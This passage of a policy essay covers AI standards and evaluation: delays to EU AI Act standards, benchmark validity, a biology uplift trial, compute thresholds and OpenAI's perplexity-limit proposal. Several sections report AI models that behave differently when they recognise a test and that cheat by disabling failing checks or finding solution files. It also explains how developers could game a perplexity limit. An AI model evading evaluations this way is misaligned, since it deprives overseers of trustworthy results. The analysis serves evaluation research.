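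Both are process-based standards, with the same limits that American regulators found in meat and fish plants. A company could follow EN 18286 carefully and still sell a system with poor recall. The company's presumption of conformity would not cover accuracy, so it would have to show by other means that it meets Article 15. Still, the records from a quality-management system could help a regulator set thresholds later, much as NERC is using its first data-centre rules to collect settings and recordings before it fixes any voltage limits.

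### Why the standards are late

One cause of the delay is missing science. Smith, who writes an online newsletter, says the Commission requested standards in areas that had no established state of the art. Bisconti and Galisai add that repeatable test methods are hard to establish for AI. Many models can give different outputs for the same input, their scores may drop sharply after small changes in the test data, and developers update them often.

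Slow procedure is another explanation for the delay. According to Smith, JTC 21 is one of the largest and most varied European standards committees ever, and it has to reach consensus on a long list of documents. Smith also says that revising the European cement standard has taken more than a decade. Engineers have tested cement for a long time, so the procedure can evidently delay a standard even when the science is mature.

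There is less evidence on staffing. Smith cites the limited resources of the standards bodies. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European experts in standardisation, published a call for specialists in accuracy and robustness to join the committee (*Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*). The call suggests a shortage of experts in the areas furthest behind, though a committee may also advertise when it has enough experts.

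Conflicting interests are the hardest cause to assess. ANEC (2025) says it saw "obfuscation" about what the standards should contain and how to draft them, along with a lack of understanding and inefficient management. ANEC took part in the work, so it could observe this directly, but it also has its own position to defend. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. In May 2025, somebody asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group, and the matter ended up with the European Ombudsman. In November 2026, the Ombudsman announced that she had asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

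The order in which the drafts appeared helps partly to separate the causes of delay. The same committee, under the same procedure, has produced drafts on risk management, logging and human oversight, but DIN lists none for accuracy or robustness. Those two subjects depend most on agreed measurements, so missing science and unsettled values probably explain much of their extra delay, perhaps together with the shortage of specialists. Missing science and unsettled values don't explain why the quality-management draft, which needed no new measurement science, reached its enquiry six months after the original deadline for the whole set. Slow procedure or a lack of people seems a more likely cause.

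### One method, different limits

Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. General standards would set out the methods, the duties to manage risk and the form of the evidence. Sector standards would add the thresholds. A miss rate that people accept in content moderation could be intolerable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis, but testers could use the same family of methods for both.

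In their medical example, the general standard would define tests for how a system performs on unfamiliar data, how it behaves under stress, and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The medical standard would set minimum rates for detecting disease and for correctly clearing healthy patients. It would also specify how common the disease is among the people tested, since that affects how many alarms are false. A rail standard could use the same tests with different limits.

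They also redefine what it means to repeat a test. Two laboratories may never get identical outputs from the same model, so they should check whether the measured properties stay stable. The laboratories would first take a baseline with the software version and random starting values fixed, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results change. Where nobody knows the right threshold, the standard could require a company to release its system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. Each provider would keep a safety case and update it whenever the system changes significantly.

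NERC already does something similar for frequency response, with one test method and a separate threshold for each grid. But NERC's method rests on a quantity that everyone measures in the same unit, which the European scheme still lacks. Bisconti and Galisai offer a plausible design but have not tested it on a real product, and Europe has not yet written the sector layer. The Omnibus regulation may help to start that layer. In its recitals, legislators say the Commission should request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and existing product law. Those standards could suit medical devices, where regulators already judge clinical performance. I expect hiring or policing to be much harder, because people agree less about what a correct decision is in those fields.

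### Whether the law should have waited

ANEC, a European consumer organisation, opposed any postponement. It argued that harmonised standards are voluntary and so cannot be a precondition for legal duties, that the risks to consumers already exist, and that companies are used to working under rules while standards evolve. BEUC, another European consumer organisation, also objected to the delay. The small-business association SME United wanted standards and official guidance to be available before the rules applied. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said the Act could not work effectively without them. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

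ANEC is right about the legal position. Under the EU's own approach to product law, legislators should word the basic requirements precisely enough for companies and authorities to assess compliance even without a standard. A duty to keep logs or document a risk assessment is probably precise enough. A duty to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy is much less clearly so, as the melanoma example shows. The legislators could have applied the first kind of duty in 2026 and postponed only the second, but they postponed all the high-risk rules.

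The Commission has two fallbacks if the standards are late again. It can adopt common specifications, binding technical requirements that it writes itself. It can also issue non-binding guidelines, which it was preparing in January 2026, when several standards were not due until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Either could come faster than a harmonised standard, but the Commission's drafters would face the same unanswered questions about accuracy.

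A member of JTC 21 has argued that disagreement among experts is less of an obstacle than it seems. If the committee cannot agree on any evidence that would show a type of system to be safe enough, it can give that type no way to comply, so leaving a system out of the standard is the strict option. The most unpredictable systems are then the easiest to deal with, because experts soon agree that they have no way to verify them. The boiler inspectors of 1852 worked on a similar principle, since a steamboat whose boiler failed the pressure test could not carry passengers, whichever theory of explosions was correct.

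This would let a committee write a binding standard before it knows how to verify every system. But its members would have to be willing to exclude products that companies want to sell, and the risk-management draft instead has providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Excluding a system would not ban it, because its provider could still try to prove compliance without the standard, though without a presumption of compliance.

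## Attempts to agree on test methods for advanced AI models

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can test a general-purpose AI model's safety before a standard exists. David Manheim, who works on AI risk, argues that people who equate safety with checking a finished system have skipped a step, because engineers specify what a system must do before they verify that it does it. He considers it meaningless to verify or even explore a model's safety without a standard, ideally one that people agree is sufficient for a particular application.

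Taken literally, that would rule out most current safety testing. One critic replied that a first standard could rest on existing tests and on red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Like a checklist, such a standard would reduce accidents without eliminating them, provided companies did not advertise compliance as proof of safety. Manheim had himself called such testing a great idea, so the two disagreed less than his wording suggests. A tester who gets a model to reveal a stranger's medical records doesn't need a standard to recognize a failure. But when testers find nothing, the result supports a claim of safety only if people have already agreed which faults to look for and how many to tolerate.

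### High-reliability engineering without a specification

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes asks what AI developers could learn from engineers whose products must work the first time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Byrnes was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages of specifications with acceptable error tolerances.

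Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor package for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what it had to do: report a quantity every so many milliseconds, within set limits on noise and drift, under defined conditions. They had models that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They collected large amounts of test data to compare with those predictions, because a mismatch would reveal something the models had left out. The package worked on its first real flight.

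Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, since much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. Byrnes argues that if developers instead listed what the AI must not do, a capable AI held to the letter of the list would find loopholes. If developers could make an AI follow the spirit of the list, the single line "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. He still thinks engineering rigour is necessary, because some mistakes by a very capable AI would be irreversible, but he says he does not know how developers could achieve it.

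A reader of Byrnes objected that engineers could at least make narrow functions very reliable, for instance by making a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Test results carry over to new conditions only if engineers understand the system well enough to extrapolate. NERC can extrapolate from small grid disturbances to large ones because the same physics governs both.

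His argument is strongest for an AI with years of freedom to act. Rules for current models can start with particular harms in particular settings. Another reader suggested a similar approach, drawing on the work of the accident researcher Nancy Leveson. In her methods, engineers specify the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. Someone then has to devise a test for each outcome.

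### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

A test is repeatable if one laboratory gets consistent results when it runs the test again, and reproducible if a different laboratory's results agree with the first's. It is valid if the score reflects what people care about, which for a safety test means that it predicts harm in use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) treats consistency and generalisability as requirements for a real science of AI testing. It contrasts such a science with the habit of rapidly producing fixed benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

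The problems start with repeatability. A model's answers vary even when testers set its "temperature", the control for randomness, to zero. One reason is that providers process requests in batches, which can slightly change the calculations. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of all those the testers could have asked, the standard error of the score is:

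√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 80 per cent on a 100-question test has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent range of about 72 to 88. With 25 questions, the range is about 64 to 96. Both ranges extend below 75 per cent, so neither test could reliably show that a model with this score meets a 75 per cent pass mark.

Results are harder to reproduce because the second laboratory may not be testing quite the same system. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), different companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One company may, for example, compress the model to save money or let it read less text at a time. The network brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

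The scoring rule can matter even more than the provider. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt. A laboratory that reports the average will publish 10 per cent. One that gives the model ten attempts and counts any success will publish 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Both have measured the same behaviour correctly. The average suits somebody who relies on the first answer, while the second figure is closer to the success rate of an attacker who can keep trying.

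Fixing every detail of the procedure would help laboratories agree, but it could make the test less valid. Models respond differently to the same wording, so a poor result with one prompt is weak evidence of what a model can do. The network therefore recommends scoring every model the same way but lets testers adapt their prompts when they want to find a model's best performance, a search called elicitation. Elicitation makes the result depend partly on the tester's skill, far more than the old boiler test did.

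### What the government institutes agreed

The network began in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and later changed its name to emphasise measurement. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that members met in San Diego in 2025, alongside the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to agree on good practice and identify open questions. The American standards agency NIST then announced a list of agreed practices and open questions in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first full guidance document, which members completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

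In that document, the network advises testers to define what they are measuring before they begin, and to say what the definition leaves out. It also advises them to keep full logs, record the model's exact version and settings, and report the uncertainty in every score. When one AI model grades another's answers, as is now common, the network recommends that people check a representative sample of the grades.

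Testers should also tune their prompts on different questions from those they use for the final score. The network calls mixing the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. A benchmark of 100 questions would then leave 20 to 30 for the final test, about the number that gave the range of 64 to 96 per cent above. But the network says the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages, so a large benchmark avoids such a wide range.

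Most of this advice is about process. The network does not choose a benchmark, set a pass mark or cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most of the special problems of testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools. So the agreement mainly covers automated tests of what a model can do, and many safety rules would need the parts it omits. UK AISI says agents are the network's next priority.

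Even within that scope, the members have not settled whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice, or which steps a laboratory should drop first when money is short. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers who follow it to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, although governments are still working out the methods.

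Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* adds that tests should match a system's purpose, its audience and how real users interact with it. A model may therefore need different tests on its own than it does inside a bank's customer-service software. Europe's accuracy standard cannot use one error rate for every product for much the same reason.

### Benchmarks that claim to measure safety

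*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 81 per cent test only for risks researchers already knew about, mostly with predetermined prompts. In 79 per cent, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, which counts a rude answer and a dangerous one equally. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with research, industry standards or similar sources. About two thirds test single exchanges, although people usually hold longer conversations. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

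Yu and colleagues also show how a benchmark score can mislead about exposure to harm. A common measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. They take the share of each kind of harmful request that the model does not decline and multiply it by how often people make that kind of request in a large collection of real conversations. The table applies their formula to their figures for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku.

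| Type of request | Share refused in the benchmark | Such requests per million | Expected to be answered per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

The refusal rates are all above 80 per cent, but the expected number of answers differs by a factor of about 800. For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues report the equivalent of 11,500 and 1,200 per million. These figures do not follow from their inputs, but their general point still holds after correction. The method also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts. It does not account for severity, so the 11 answers about self-harm could matter more than the 9,010 about sex.

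Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. For scenarios about suicide attempts, they estimated a burden of potential harm 14 times as large for one OpenAI model as for one Anthropic model. But both models gave inadequate answers in 12.5 per cent of cases. The gap comes mainly from the number of users, because the OpenAI model had an estimated 59 per cent of the market and the Anthropic model 3 per cent. An AI model graded the answers, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77 per cent of a sample of only 30 answers.

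A regulator would have to choose between limiting the failure rate, which treats both companies alike, and limiting total harm, which demands more of the larger one. NERC chose the second approach for frequency response, requiring larger operators to provide more.

Yu and colleagues also suggest adding a safety margin to benchmark results, as engineers do. The boiler inspectors of 1852, for example, tested at one and a half times the working pressure. Nobody has an equivalent scale for the difficulty of prompts, so it is unclear what a test "one and a half times as hard" as ordinary use would be.

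### Biological uplift

Researchers can assess actual harm more directly by measuring what people manage to do with a model's help, known as uplift. Biology is the most prominent case because governments and AI companies worry that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Leading models already outscore experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge helps people do laboratory work. LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind chatbots. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a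 fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Researchers gave them the goals but no protocols, and assessors judged the results without knowing each person's group.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI access did, compared with five without it. Other analyses of the same trial are more favourable to the models.

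| What the researchers counted | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, everyone | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, only people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A "typical" task, estimated by pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 |

Only the third row is statistically significant by the usual test. It deserves some caution because attendance may have depended on how well the work was going, and because a few of many comparisons will be significant by chance. Hong and colleagues added the pooled estimate after the trial, and its plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. The models probably helped people get further, but the trial did not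 show that they helped people finish the tasks.

The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA fragments and chemicals when participants had to choose them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The written tests therefore poorly predicted what novices could achieve with the models, which is a failure of validity.

Suppose a rule prohibited the release of any model that doubles a novice's chance of success. This trial could not enforce it, because the 95 per cent range for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 and so includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from a success rate p₁ to p₂:

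n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ at 6.6 per cent and p₂ at 13.2 per cent, each group would need about 320 people, roughly four times as many as in this trial. An easier task would need fewer people because more would succeed, but it would represent less of a real attacker's work.

A trial's results also depend on who takes part. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on growing cells, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so the trial cannot show how much a model would help a trained biologist or a novice who could consult an expert. The models also ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than the risk from the products on sale.

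The participants also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. A developer that releases a new model every few months would replace the tested model before a trial like this ended. Waymo has a similar problem because software updates can make its crash statistics outdated, but its cars produce new data every day. A regulator could use a faster written test for each new model and run an occasional laboratory trial to check how well the written test predicts real performance. It would have to repeat the check as models and users improve.

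All of this depends on the decision the result will inform. UK AISI summarises advice from the French institute INESIA that evaluators with limited resources should first ask who will use a result and what finding would change the next step. For uplift, the answer would amount to an acceptance threshold, but Hong and colleagues' trial shows that the regulator would also have to specify the task, the people and the measure of success.

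### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-designed test can fail if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The network warns that a model's behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests an evaluation, such as an artificial scenario or the format of a known benchmark. Some models' written reasoning refers to being tested, but other models may detect a test without any reference to it in their reasoning, and nobody has a settled way to measure how often that happens.

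Test recognition can make failures much harder to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 tasks in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, 3,000 trials would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure. If it recognised nine tests out of ten, only 300 of those trials would be informative, and the chance would drop to about 26 per cent. The tester would usually see 3,000 clean results and could not tell how many to discount.

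American truck engines allegedly did something similar, meeting emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeding them on the road. Regulators were eventually able to measure emissions from moving trucks. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to monitor real use, or to build tests from real users' requests so that they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. Both are difficult for rare and serious harms, because testers cannot wait for someone to attempt an attack, and the model may detect that even a realistic simulation is a test.

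Models can also get high scores by cheating, such as by looking up benchmark answers online, disabling a check that their code fails, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, whereas recognising a test may make it look safer than it is. Because these errors are in opposite directions, a regulator could not correct for both with one cautious adjustment. The network recommends that testers read the logs, search them for both kinds of behaviour, and report any sign that a model knew about the test.

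### Secret questions and public methods

Test developers often keep their questions private so that companies cannot train models on them. In biology and cybersecurity, the questions themselves may also be dangerous. But an outside laboratory can't repeat a test it has never seen. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should report enough for others to understand and trust a result. According to UK AISI's description of the proposal, evaluators would publish their aims and methods but withhold hazardous data and details of successful attacks.

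*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST opened a service in July to grade models in selected areas on data available nowhere else. Restricting the data makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also makes everyone depend on one laboratory's judgement. Members of the international network could reduce that dependence by exchanging questions confidentially, so that a second government laboratory could repeat a result without the test becoming public.

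The American centre for this work is part of NIST, a government agency. It used to be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, but by November 2026 NIST was calling it CAISSI, probably because a September executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The National Institutes of Health interprets the new term using the existing legal definition of AI (*USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so it would include a spam filter. Anyone comparing American guidance with foreign standards will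 need to know that the new term keeps the old definition.

A president can change the vocabulary of the centre's technical documents by order, and NIST lists measuring "foreign political bias" in models as part of the centre's work. The new name does not show that anybody has interfered with its measurements, but companies and other governments may reasonably ask how well its methods would withstand political pressure. NERC, as a private body, is further from government but must manage pressure from the industry instead.

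The main American arrangements with AI developers are also voluntary. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the president announced a safety pact in September after meeting executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials may learn a good deal about a particular model from tests under such a pact, but the tests can't contribute to a technical standard unless the government publishes the methods, because otherwise nobody else could check whether a model meets the standard.

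In its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), NIST said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The draft is meant for voluntary adoption, and the international network based much of its own document on it. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, the centre's researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman also describe AI measurement as a field with important open questions.

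Uplift is one of the subjects still at the draft stage. NIST released SP 2400-801 on 24 November 2026, announcing it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments until 22 February. The centre also uses "uplift" for gains in workers' productivity. The same method could measure both productivity gains and biosecurity risks, since each test compares people who have AI with people who don't, but the acceptance thresholds would differ because an employer would set a minimum uplift and a biosecurity regulator a maximum.

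## Training compute and perplexity as numerical limits

Uplift trials are too slow to keep up with new models. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States based their rules on training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model, which a developer can work out before training starts. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Both are proxies, regulated because they are easy to measure and seem to track the risk. They are the closest AI has come to a numerical standard like the power grid's 60 hertz.

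### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out to train a model. Engineers usually count floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. For an ordinary language model they use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter, two to predict the token and four to correct the parameters afterwards. A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers and completed tasks, comes later and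 adds to the total.

A model trained with more than 10^25 but fewer than 10^26 floating-point operations would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

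These thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, not whether a model passes or fails. Similarly, NERC's draft standards for data centres apply to sites of 50 MW or more, but that figure doesn't mark the point at which a site becomes dangerous to the grid. The grid has separate acceptance thresholds, such as the largest permissible fall in frequency, while the AI laws have none.

### Capable models below the line

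The laws assume that more training compute means a more capable model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this assumption was weakening because companies had begun to improve results by letting models reason for longer when answering. He also cited evidence that the gains from pretraining were running out. OpenAI's figures for 2026 contradict that evidence, but his concern about the laws has held up.

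On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that pushed the frontier of capability. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

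The word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for exceptions. Forum commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have needed more compute. He guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that, with methods developed since then, the same capability requires about a third as much compute. If both guesses are right, Anthropic could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. Nesov's estimates also depend on the precision of the arithmetic, because chips can do many more eight-bit operations than sixteen-bit ones in the same time, but the statute counts them equally.

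The case for keeping a compute threshold is that it works as a first filter. Developers know the figure in advance, auditors can check it against chip records and electricity bills, and it spares thousands of small developers from rules meant for a few large ones. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork. McCandlish accepts this reasoning. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June it has argued for 10^25, although it expects the change to cover more of its own models than most rivals' models. But a lower threshold would need regular revision. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, that fall would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about two years.

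This defence works for a filter backed by another way to catch what it misses, as in the EU. It is weaker for agreements that would use compute limits to hold AI back. backslashN called the disclosure bad news for proposed treaties that would have inspectors monitor large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough.

### How to calculate perplexity

OpenAI's proposal avoids part of this problem by measuring the trained model. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist argues that developers should compare models by perplexity. A language model reads a text and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next:

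perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a text. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which average 2 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. Any other base would give the same perplexity. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

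Developers usually publish the average negative log-probability, before it is exponentiated to give perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this average, with natural logarithms, is the log-perplexity on OpenAI's chart, also called the cross-entropy loss. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, or a perplexity of about 2.14. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732, or a perplexity of about 2.08.

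Perplexity depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. In the example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.25, or 1 in 256, which is 8 bits. Suppose another company's software splits the same text into eight shorter tokens, and its model also gives the whole text a probability of 1 in 256. The average is now 1 bit per token and the perplexity is 2, although neither model predicts the text better. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so without an adjustment, Anthropic's models would look much closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy.

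One adjustment is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units computers use to store it. If the example takes up 16 bytes, both models score 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5 bits per byte. This removes the effect of tokenisation when both companies use the same text, but they still have to choose which text to use. Computer code full of standard phrases is easier to predict than poetry, and a model trained on a lot of code will score better on code than on medical notes. The amount of text in a byte also varies by language, because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

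OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. This guards against memorised answers, but rivals cannot repeat the test without the code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits the set is small. It also says OpenAI's curve may have an uncorrected break where the company changed its tokeniser for GPT-4o.

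### A limit without a number

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone he suggested was a successor to current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be.

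OpenAI may reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports a trend that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. From 0.732 in November, the faster rate would bring the loss to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced the acceleration, so the estimate is rough.

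On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, expanded the idea into a proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

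### Anthropic's figures

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and considers loss an excellent research tool, but he objects to basing a limit on it. His first objection is that pretraining loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

To show this, he compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so losses can be compared only within a company. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. The table gives some of the figures reported by 机器之心.

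| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
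| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. In a milder case from Anthropic's list, the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores slightly lower. Over the whole range, though, models with much lower losses are far more capable at both companies, so loss is still informative about capability.

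*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities but no ceiling. A high loss is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, even though a low loss is good evidence that it can do a lot. This is a problem for a safety limit that permits models with high loss, because the regulator needs to know that those models lack the dangerous abilities.

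### How to make a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but a loss limit would give them a reason to want a worse result, which is easy to produce.

Suppose models with a loss below 0.70 are not allowed, and a new model has a loss of 0.69. The developer could adjust the output to move 1 per cent of each plausible token's probability to nonsense tokens. Each correct token then gets 0.99 times its earlier probability, which adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, to the loss. The loss is now just over 0.70, so the model is allowed. It is practically as useful as before because its ranking of the plausible tokens has not changed.

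An auditor who looked inside the model would find that trick. The methods Kaplan lists are harder to police because a developer might choose them for honest reasons. The developer could change how quickly learning slows at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let its training data drift away from the format of the test text. A worse pretraining loss would barely hurt the developer's business because customers don't choose products by that figure. But to get a worse score on a broad capability index, the developer would have to weaken the product or lie about the result.

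Commenters disagree about how serious a problem gaming is for a perplexity limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thought it would surely be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Manheim agreed that a developer could deliberately do this on a known text, but thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game. Compute seems somewhat harder to game, since the use of chips and electricity leaves evidence outside the model. But a developer can still shift work to steps that may not count towards a training run, such as having a large model write training data for a smaller one.

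### A push toward reinforcement learning

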